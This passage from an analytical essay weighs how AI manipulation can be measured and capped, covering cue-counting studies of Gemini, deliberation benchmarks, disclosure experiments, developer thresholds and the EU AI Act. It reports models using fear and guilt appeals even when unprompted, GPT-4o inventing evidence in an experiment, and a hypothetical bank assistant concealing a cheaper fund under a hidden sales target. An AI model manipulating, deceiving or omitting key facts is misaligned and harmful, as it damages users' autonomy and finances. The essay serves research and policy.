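| Appeal to guilt | making someone feel they are acting badly | suggesting that her caution will leave her children paying for her care |
| False promises | offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | promising that the fund will double in a year |
| False urgency or scarcity | pressing for a decision with a limited timeframe or supply | claiming that the fund closes tonight |
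| Social conformity pressure | pushing someone to follow a group's norms | remarking that sensible people her age have all switched |
| Othering and maligning | attaching bad qualities to another group, or blaming it unfairly | blaming timid savers for the state of the economy |
| Doubt in environment | undermining trust in surrounding people and institutions | hinting that newspapers and independent advisers hide the truth |
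| Doubt in perception | undermining trust in one's own memory or judgement | insisting that she had already agreed to invest |

Another AI model then labelled every reply Gemini gave in the policy experiments. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering, compared with 8.8% with non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering.

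The 8.8% is a concern for operators because nobody had asked for those cues. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations in which a second AI played the participant. In these, the rate was 1.9% when Gemini was instructed to help the user reach a decision, and 22.3% when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Simulated users seem to draw out more cues than real ones, so these rates are unreliable, but the gap between them suggests that a sales target alone could make the bank's assistant more manipulative.

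The judge is a weak point. It was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but on a set of mostly borderline replies it matched human raters only 57% of the time. A limit that allowed cues in, say, 5% of replies would depend heavily on such borderline cases.

#### What the cues did to people

For efficacy, Akbulut and colleagues reported odds ratios. In finance, the explicitly steered AI argued against the first choice of 502 people, of whom 327 switched to the other fund and 175 did not. Among people whose cards opposed their first choice, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is:

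(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44

A ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their first view | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
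| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Agreed to act (sign a petition or see an adviser) | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

(People counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already leaned towards.)

In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. About 49% of people switched sides with steering and 46% without it. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the AI's position, while those who encountered othering or attempts to make them doubt their environment were more likely to.

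Those links do not show that appealing to fear backfires. Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of links they tested.

Health and finance fit the pattern less well. Explicit steering was more effective than non-explicit steering on both belief measures in health, and at strengthening people's initial views in finance. The judge counted cues only in the policy experiments, so it is unclear whether extra cues were responsible. Akbulut and colleagues therefore conclude only that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy. Still, the policy result shows that a limit on propensity cannot replace a limit on efficacy, or the reverse, because the two versions of Gemini were nearly identical in efficacy even though one used manipulative cues far more often.

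#### Differences between domains and countries

By the odds ratios, people were most open to influence about money and least about health. But the ratios depend on the cards as much as on the AI. Only 17% of people who read the finance cards strengthened their first view, compared with 58% of those who read the health cards. With explicit steering, the shares were 49% in finance and 59% in health. So the AI's big advantage on this measure in finance came largely from how little the finance cards strengthened people's views. Switching sides is better evidence that finance is different, because with explicit steering 65% of people switched in finance and 55% in health.

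Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have convinced people because they looked like reviews from other users. Gemini's built-in caution about health may also have made it less persuasive, and participants found it more repetitive and less helpful on that topic. The bank's results would also depend on the comparison it chose. Its assistant would look harmless if tested against an aggressive sales brochure instead of a neutral fact sheet.

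Results also varied by country: participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, they were more likely to take an action or commit money even though their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons pool the AI conversations with the cards, so they don't show that the AI had a bigger advantage in India. Still, a threshold based on British customers' beliefs would be a poor guide to what Indian customers do.

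The eight cues also don't include flattery or cherry-picking, both of which are in El-Sayed and colleagues' list of persuasive mechanisms. An assistant that misled someone entirely by leaving out information could score zero.

### Testing by reflection

The reflection test compares people's views after talking to an AI with the views they would have reached through careful thought. The latter are hard to determine. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) derives them from Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again.

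Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants. They had 4,088 other Americans each talk to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed a topic from the polls, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only standing instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

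For each of 65 proposals, the researchers calculated the average change in support after the AI conversations and in the original poll. For example, if reflection made poll participants more supportive of nuclear power and less supportive of a wealth tax, a model passes when its users tend to shift in those same directions.

The two sets of changes were positively correlated for questions about both US policy (p = 0.02) and how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values do not measure their strength. People who had chatted about travel showed no such pattern, so the discussion itself must have mattered. The six models had very similar effects.

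A correlation also does not measure how far opinion moved. An AI that moved opinion three times as far as the poll did on every proposal would still have a correlation of 1. The reflection test can therefore add a check on direction to a cap on efficacy, but it cannot replace the cap.

In the US policy polls, discussion between people narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less inclined to do with each other, but they have not confirmed this.

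#### Is deliberation a fair standard?

People can accept Deliberative Polling without agreeing on the right answer, which is its main attraction. Fact-checkers can't settle how much tax the rich should pay in the way they can establish that aircraft do not spray mind-altering chemicals. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax might still agree that balanced briefings and an argument with the other side are a good way to think about it. Participants also learn things, which suggests that reasons account for at least some of the change in their views.

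Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can write the briefings from a "view from nowhere". They also note that the method grew out of Western liberal democracy and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. An AI might also do better than a poll by supplying a relevant fact that the briefing omitted, but it would get a lower score for doing so.

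In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. They also accept that an AI could move people in the right direction with bad arguments. For these reasons, they do not want developers to train models towards a perfect correlation, but they would be concerned by a correlation of zero, and especially by a negative one.

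Deliberation seems a reasonable standard for public questions when used as an alarm in this way, but it fits private decisions less well. A community has to settle on one tax policy, whereas a bank's customers can sensibly make different choices. The bank could give a few hundred customers balanced briefings and independent advisers, and see how many invested their savings. Even if most of them did so after careful thought, that would be no reason for the woman to invest money she needs next spring.

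### Testing by disclosure

The disclosure test is whether the influence survives once the person learns how it was done. If the woman moved her savings because of the fund's low fees, they should still appeal to her after she learns that the bank told its assistant to promote the fund. If she moved them because of an invented deadline, her reason disappears once she learns the deadline wasn't real.

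The simplest way to run the test is to warn people beforehand. In *Just the Facts*, DebunkBot lowered belief by 9.1 points among people who knew it would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 among those who did not. The difference could easily be due to chance. But this kind of warning tells people only that the AI is meant to influence them. A shopper can see the word "Sponsored" and still not know which comparisons the chatbot left out. That may be why labels had so little effect in the experiments on sponsored products, while a full explanation afterwards had more.

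A stronger form of disclosure comes after the conversation and covers the methods used. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an ethical duty to provide it because they had deliberately misled participants. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims.

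The averages showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the disclosure and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected any false claims the AI had made while arguing against a theory, and the original effect survived. Only the influence that rested mostly on true claims lasted, which is what a good test should show.

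Yet the second conversation both told people that the AI had misled them and gave them reasons to disbelieve the theory, so it is impossible to say which had more effect. Belief ended below its starting point, which suggests that the reasons mattered. A cleaner experiment would reveal the AI's methods without arguing about the theory.

People's reactions to disclosure aren't always a good guide to whether the influence was manipulative. Someone may abandon a sound investment because they are angry at the bank, or defend a bad one because they have already told their family about it. Disclosure also requires someone to know what to disclose, which is easy when the bank wrote the instruction but much harder when a model has picked up a habit of flattery in training.

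### One conversation, three verdicts

Suppose the bank's assistant has a hidden instruction to promote the fund but tells the woman nothing false. It shows her how inflation has reduced the value of cash savings, what the fund earned over ten years, how badly it did in its worst year, and that it charges 1% a year. It doesn't mention that another company sells a nearly identical fund for 0.2%, and she moves £20,000 into the one it promoted.

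A reviewer checks the transcript for the eight cues and finds none, so the conversation passes the process test. Suppose the bank has also run its exercise with the briefings and independent advisers, and most customers with similar savings moved some of their cash into funds. The conversation then passes the reflection test. Finally, the bank tells her about the instruction and the cheaper fund. She asks for her money back so that she can buy the cheaper fund, which would save her about £160 a year, so the conversation fails the disclosure test.

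The process test missed the problem because it looks for cues in what an AI writes, and the problem was something the AI left out. A reviewer could look for omissions too, but would have to know what other companies were selling. The reflection test missed it because the informed customers had also moved from cash into funds, and the test compares only the direction of the move, not what customers paid. It would have found no problem even if she, unlike most of them, had needed the money soon. The disclosure test caught the problem, but only after the transfer, and only because someone at the bank was willing to tell her.

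Suppose instead that the bank's fund is the cheapest available, but when the woman hesitates, the assistant greatly exaggerates her risk of being poor in old age. Her choice still goes in the same direction as that of the informed customers. When she learns about the exaggeration, she keeps the fund and says she needed a push. This time the assistant's influence fails only the process test.

Even that objection depends on the bank's threshold. If one of the assistant's 25 replies contained the exaggeration, its cue rate was 4%, less than half the rate Akbulut and colleagues measured when nobody had told Gemini to manipulate. The assistant would pass under a 5% limit but fail under a rule against any serious appeal to fear.

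Suppose a bank frightens a customer while she is making a decision, and she is content afterwards. Whether the bank should still worry depends on whether frightening her was wrong in itself or wrong only if it reduced her autonomy. Her contentment is weak evidence that it did not, because she cannot know what she would have decided without the scare.

For an influence limit, when a test can run may matter more than which test is best in principle. Of the three, only the process test can run while the woman is still talking to the assistant, so only it could stop the transfer. The bank could use the other two on samples of customers to find out what its list of cues is missing. In the case of the cheaper fund, a few dozen follow-up interviews would probably have revealed the omission, and the bank could then have required the assistant to mention cheaper equivalents before anyone moved their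 savings.

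## General thresholds set by developers and European law

A bank can tailor a limit to its own product because it knows what its customers are deciding and what they stand to lose. Legislators and the developer of the underlying model usually don't know this, and their rules have to cover companions, search engines and savings assistants. Most of the general thresholds they have produced concern very serious harm, and few include a number.

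### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the protocol it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Under the current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company calls this CCL exploratory and says it may change substantially because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

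The framework does not define most of these words, so their meaning has to come from ordinary usage and from how the company tests its models.

"Systematically" suggests an effect that the model can produce reliably in many conversations, so one user talked into something reckless by a chatbot would not be enough. "Substantially" concerns the size of the change, but the company gives no minimum. The 12-point shifts in the political experiments might be substantial in a close referendum but trivial in a survey about holidays. The phrase "beliefs and behavior" seems to require both, so a model that changed opinions without changing actions would not meet the threshold. Developers have to test the two separately, since the petition experiments found almost no relationship between them.

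"Identified high stakes contexts" are presumably situations the company has chosen in advance, though the framework doesn't list them. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind explains that it concentrated on high-risk domains where its experts considered severe harm most plausible, but it doesn't name them there. Limiting the CCL to identified contexts makes testing manageable, because nobody can run an experiment on every subject people discuss with a chatbot, but the CCL could then miss a dangerous use that nobody had thought of.

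"Severe scale" sets the bar much higher than the other phrases do. The harm must be "additional" to what would happen without generative AI, and "expected", which means weighted by its probability. Suppose a bank's assistant talks to a million savers and persuades an extra 10% of them to give up insured savings, and they lose £2,000 each on average:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × £2,000 = £200 million

Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", but the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The savers' losses would be about a thousand times too small to meet that standard. A CCL with a similar threshold would not protect them, even though the assistant had cost 100,000 people money they could not easily replace.

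The CCL is also a threshold for misuse. It concerns what a hostile person or group could do with a model, so it only indirectly covers a model that manipulates people without being asked to. The cues that Akbulut and colleagues found when Gemini 3 Pro had no instruction to manipulate would not by themselves put a model anywhere near the CCL.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might escape human control. It set none for manipulation, although it left room to add levels later. For ordinary users, this is probably the largest gap in the framework, because most of the harm an assistant could do to a saver or a patient would be significant but not severe.

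#### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its CCLs to flag that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. Waiting until a model reached the CCL would leave little time to prepare. An alert can be based on test results, expert judgement and other information. When a model triggers an alert, the company works out how close the model is to the CCL, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards.

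The plan can also include changing the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This makes sense when a test is too easy. In cybersecurity, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, passing the alert threshold. But it could not complete any of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the CCL.

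The same flexibility makes the alerts hard for outsiders to check. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework, which Google DeepMind describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but if a model ever reached the alert threshold for manipulation and the company then raised it, outsiders could not judge the decision without knowing the old and new thresholds.

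#### The Gemini 3 Pro result

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the manipulation CCL. Google DeepMind based this conclusion mainly on an experiment with 610 people in the UK, which used an early version of the method behind the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. In the AI condition, which included 421 people, the developers told the model which position to argue for and gave it a set of optional manipulative techniques. A control group of 189 people read flashcards.

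On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. It was not significantly more effective than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that the results did not come near the alert thresholds.

The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition. It could easily have missed a smaller improvement, and several small improvements in a row could add up to a large one. Comparing each new model with the same older model would help detect this gradual increase.

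Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both when told to manipulate and when told only to help the user reach a decision. This did not count against it, because Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is near the CCL. The company found no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring them. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. That test measured how often the model produces harmful material on request, which is little evidence of whether the material would persuade anyone.

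The company does not state the alert threshold for manipulation in the framework or in its account of this result. Readers learn that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the threshold, but they cannot tell whether reaching it would have taken twice the effect or ten times the effect.

Google has since released more capable models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, up from fewer than four for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes sections on threat models and independent testing. On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a still newer model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists its safety documentation, had no entry for Carbon after an update on 5 November. The Gemini 3 Pro result is therefore a better guide to how Google applies its threshold than to how manipulative its current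 models could be.

#### After a model reaches the CCL

Reaching the CCL does not automatically stop a release. Under the framework, Google DeepMind would go through these steps:

1. It develops safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, account suspensions and checks on users' identities.
2. It tests whether people can get around them, and assesses the risk that remains.
3. It writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
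4. An internal governance body decides whether to allow the release.

These steps apply to external releases. For misuse risks, they do not restrict further development or ordinary use inside the company. The framework also recommends protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against insiders and well-resourced criminal or political groups. Google DeepMind advises against costlier protection because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than other threats, giving society a chance to defend itself.

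When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may consider what other public models can do. If they are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This argument is sound for a single release, but every developer can make it about the others' models. If they all do, the whole industry could cross a threshold without any developer having to respond.

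In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, criticised the framework as vague. It credited the company with covering manipulation but urged it to make its thresholds measurable. It also found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, which matters because even a precise threshold would be of limited use if nobody had the authority to act on it.

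Other developers test for this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, treats harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

### A numerical line at 60%

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, set a yellow line for persuasion at a success rate of 60%. Under their system, developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone, they should suspend development or deployment.

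Most of the models tested fell into the yellow zone for persuasion, while none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. This shows only that the persuasion line was easier to cross, not that persuasion was the more urgent danger, because the lines for different risks do not measure a common quantity.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Suppose 60% of people end up agreeing with a model. If 35% would have agreed after reading a leaflet, the odds ratio is:

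(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 2.8

If 55% would have agreed after reading the leaflet, the ratio is only:

(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 1.2

The model is exactly at the threshold in both cases, though in the second it adds very little. Akbulut and colleagues' results show that this problem is real. When Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to manipulate, 65% of participants switched to the other investment fund, a raw rate that would put the model over the threshold. But 35% switched after reading one-sided cards.

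Like any cap on the size of an effect, the threshold also doesn't account for how a model persuades people, so a developer whose model crossed it would still have to find out whether the model was manipulating anyone.

No experiment of this kind could establish that a model had crossed a red line. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, such as large-scale harm to the public. A study with volunteers can show that a model changes minds, but researchers cannot ethically let it ruin participants or provoke a riot to see whether it can. They would need a measurable result that reliably predicts such harm. An 80% success rate would not be enough, because a model might reach it on questions people have no strong opinions about and still fail completely to persuade them to do something dangerous.

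Version 1.5, which the laboratory published in February 2026, tested how well newly released models persuade other language models. Such tests are inexpensive and put nobody at risk, so a developer can repeat them for every new version. They are less informative about people, because simulated users do not always respond as real ones do. A rise in model-to-model persuasion is a good reason to run a human experiment, but it cannot establish that 60% of people would give in.

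#### When most models cross the line

A line that most models have crossed may still be useful if crossing it requires a particular response, although it can no longer distinguish the dangerous models or give early warning. A rule that any car able to exceed 30 miles an hour must have good brakes is useful even though it covers nearly every car. Similarly, if the yellow line meant that any persuasive model must refuse to work towards a hidden sales target, it would make sense for the line to apply to most models.

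"Strengthened mitigations" is too general to work in that way. A developer could add a content filter, report that it had responded and release the model. If competitors' models are also in the yellow zone, the developer has a commercial reason to treat yellow as normal. Raising the line to 75% would restore the warning but remove the response for every model between the current line and the new one. It would be better to keep the first line, attach specific safeguards to it, and add a second line based on something closer to harm, such as how often people act against their own stated interests after a conversation.

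### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion but later removed it. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion. A model rated medium was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

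In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o's articles against articles by professional writers. The AI's articles were not more persuasive overall but did better in three of 12 cases, and OpenAI rated the model borderline medium for persuasion. It was the only category in which GPT-4o scored above low.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its framework. The new version covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its written rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

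There is a reasonable case for the change. The definition of severe harm requires thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no experiment has linked a persuasive chatbot to harm on that scale. Shifts in opinion usually take time and mostly fade. The old scale also measured how persuasive a model was regardless of whether it persuaded people with good reasons, so a company might have held back an excellent tutor for being too convincing.

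Critics thought OpenAI was removing a safeguard just as it was becoming necessary. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were growing more persuasive. Later evidence has supported his premise. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat champion debaters, a much higher standard than the typical human writing OpenAI had used for its medium rating. But the AI's effect mostly disappeared within months, which gives some support to OpenAI's judgment about the severity of the risk.

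A more practical objection is that neither replacement obliges OpenAI to test a new model's persuasiveness before releasing it. The ban on political campaigning applies to what customers do with the model, and OpenAI can enforce it only after noticing a violation. Written rules for the model's behaviour describe how it should act, but they do not measure how strongly it could affect people if someone got around them. If a bank used the model to sell investments, the campaigning ban would not apply, and the first sign of trouble might be a rise in complaints from the bank's customers.

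Google DeepMind and OpenAI respond differently to a similar observation. Google DeepMind considers harm from manipulation relatively slow, so it recommends moderate security but keeps the critical capability level (CCL). OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the harm would be rapid or irreversible. Google DeepMind's approach seems better for a risk that researchers understand poorly, because the company has to keep testing for it. OpenAI's approach is easier to defend if those tests cannot distinguish a useful persuader from a dangerous one.

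OpenAI's own framework of April 2025 leaves out harmful manipulation, but in July 2025 the company signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assess their most capable models for that risk.

### The prohibitions in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the EU's AI Act ban certain manipulative practices. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They cover anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it, so they could apply to both the developer of an assistant and the bank that deploys it.

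A ban applies only if all of its elements are present. The European Commission explained how it interprets these elements in its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, which have the final say on what the Act means.

#### Technique or vulnerability

Article 5(1)(a) first limits the techniques it covers to subliminal ones, which work beyond a person's awareness, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. An image flashed too briefly to notice would be subliminal, and a cloned voice that convinces someone she is talking to her son would be deceptive.

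The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly enough that it can cover a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. It considers what a technique is designed or objectively aims to do, and accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the way developers reward it. This avoids some of the philosophical difficulty of saying whether an AI can intend anything. Someone still has to show that the system used a prohibited technique, and an isolated factual error would not usually be enough.

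Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even when the system uses no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. One of the Commission's examples is a system that targets people in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. Such an advertisement could exploit their need for cash even if it stated its terms accurately.

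The list of vulnerabilities is fairly short. In the Commission's view, a social or economic situation can be temporary, such as unemployment, but loneliness does not qualify by itself because anyone can be lonely. So an assistant that exploited a prosperous widow's loneliness would probably fall outside (b), although it could still fall under (a) if it used manipulative techniques. Similarly, the woman with the savings account is easier to frighten because she fears being poor in old age, but that fear is not a listed vulnerability unless it results from her age or her actual finances.

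#### Material distortion

The system must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Under (a), this means appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows the idea from EU consumer law, which has long applied it to misleading and aggressive sales practices.

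Because the ban covers practices with the "objective or effect" of distorting decisions, an operator can be liable for a distortion it never intended. If it did design an assistant to distort decisions, having other motives as well is no defence. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits pushes vulnerable users into extreme exercise without rest or water. The ban can apply even though the provider wanted users to be healthy, if it could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer serious harm.

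In (b), the legislators left out the words about an informed decision. A lender can exploit the situation of someone who desperately needs money even if she understands the loan perfectly when she takes it.

The condition that a person "would not have otherwise taken" the decision raises the same problem as measuring influence on an individual. An experiment could show that the assistant raised the share of customers who gave up insured savings from 20% to 30%. About 10 of every 30 customers who gave them up would have done so because of the assistant (assuming it discouraged nobody from doing so), but the experiment could not identify which 10. This evidence would be more useful to a regulator investigating the assistant than to a customer trying to prove that it changed her decision. The transcript could help her, especially if the assistant had invented a deadline and she agreed in her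 next message.

#### Significant harm

The distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under both (a) and (b) it can fall on someone other than the person the system influenced. An assistant that persuaded a man to attack his neighbour could be covered even if the man himself was unharmed.

The Act does not set a threshold for harm in euros or in medical terms. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also considers harm that builds up over time. According to Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the provider need not have intended the harm.

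This element excludes a lot of manipulation. If the bank's assistant hid a cheaper fund, the woman might lose £160 a year on her £20,000. That is unlikely to count as significant for her, although a regulator could argue that the total across many customers does. If the assistant exaggerated her risk of poverty and she ended up with a suitable, cheap investment, there may be no harm. The case would be much stronger if the assistant invented a deadline that led her to invest money she needed for a house, and the market then fell by a third, so that she lost £6,700 and could no longer buy the house.

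The Act therefore protects people mainly from outcome harm, and uses process harm as one of the conditions. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a European consumer law, applies to some cases the Act doesn't cover. It prohibits traders from misleading consumers or leaving out important information when this is likely to change their economic decisions, and it doesn't require significant harm. A complaint about the hidden cheaper fund would probably have a better chance under the Directive than under the AI Act, though a bank might answer that it has no general duty to advertise its competitors.

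#### The exceptions in Recital 29

Recital 29 narrows the bans in several ways. One is to exempt lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, if it follows the relevant medical standards, including the patient's explicit consent where the law requires it. Without this exemption, a therapist might hesitate to use an AI system that gradually exposes a patient with a phobia to what they fear, because the treatment works partly by overriding the patient's first reaction.

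Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with the law. The words "in themselves" mean that an ordinary practice could still be prohibited when the other elements are present. For example, a bank that advertises a fund with a fabricated deadline may not defend the deadline by calling it advertising.

Recital 29 also addresses distortion caused by factors outside the AI system and beyond the control of the provider or the deployer. If they could not reasonably have foreseen or reduced the distortion, it may not be possible to assume that they intended it. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the government is abolishing deposit insurance, and a panicked customer asks the bank's assistant to move her money. The bank could blame the newspaper report. That excuse would be much weaker if the assistant had repeated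 the story after the bank learned it was false, because the problem would by then have been foreseeable and easy to fix.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Article 5 deals with particular systems and uses. A separate part of the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public from the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice (July 2025). Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

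The Code describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The drafters were especially concerned about long conversations and about influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

The Code's definition is broader than Google DeepMind's CCL because the target can be a single powerful person. A model that misled a central banker before an interest-rate decision might qualify after one conversation, whereas the word "systematically" in the CCL suggests that it requires a repeatable effect. The Code's definition is narrower than Article 5 because it covers only large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which excludes an assistant that manipulates one ordinary saver, however serious the harm to her.

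The Code includes persuasion among the means of manipulation, but an honest public health campaign also uses persuasion to strategically change the behaviour of a large population. Assessors have to rely on the word "distortion" to tell the two apart, and the Code gives no test for distortion. They will have to use their own, such as whether the claims were accurate or whether people would still agree after learning how the campaign worked.

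Signatories must describe specific scenarios in which a model could cause each risk, and define measurable risk tiers. At least one tier should normally lie above the model's current level, so that the developer knows what it is trying to avoid. The signatories' taskforce, which discusses how to apply the Code, took up risk scenarios for harmful manipulation in March 2026. To be useful, a scenario must specify who would use the model, whom they would target and how the harm would follow. "Election interference" is too vague to test, but a testable scenario might involve a foreign group that uses a model to persuade thousands of undecided voters not to vote, by giving them false information about polling places. An assessor could then measure whether the model would cooperate, how many people it convinced, and what it would cost to reach them. The studies of persuasion outside the laboratory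 suggest that reaching people is the hardest part.

A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it from the market. It must give its framework and risk assessment to the EU's AI Office, but it can publish a shorter version. A company may therefore disclose a numerical threshold to regulators but not to the public. Secrecy is a reasonable precaution for tests that could teach people to build a weapon. The case for it is weaker for manipulation, because publishing the size of the effect that triggers an alert would not teach anyone how to produce that effect.

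### How the thresholds compare

| Threshold | What it measures | Public number | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | Signs that a model may soon reach the CCL | None in the framework | Further analysis and a response plan, which may move the threshold |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation CCL | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour with severe harm | None | Safeguards, a safety case and an internal decision on release |
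| Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line | Persuasion success rate | 60% | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Persuasion is not a tracked category | None | No response under the framework |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | A technique or exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour and significant harm | None | The practice is illegal, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
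| Code of Practice | Large-scale or high-stakes manipulation | Each developer sets its own tiers | Safeguards, restrictions or no release |

The only threshold with a public number is the one least informative about harm, probably because a success rate is easy to calculate, whereas a regulator deciding whether harm is "significant" needs to know what happened to someone. A number would make Article 5 more predictable, but with a fixed sum of, say, €5,000, a millionaire's bad investment could count as significant harm when the loss of a poor family's rent did not.

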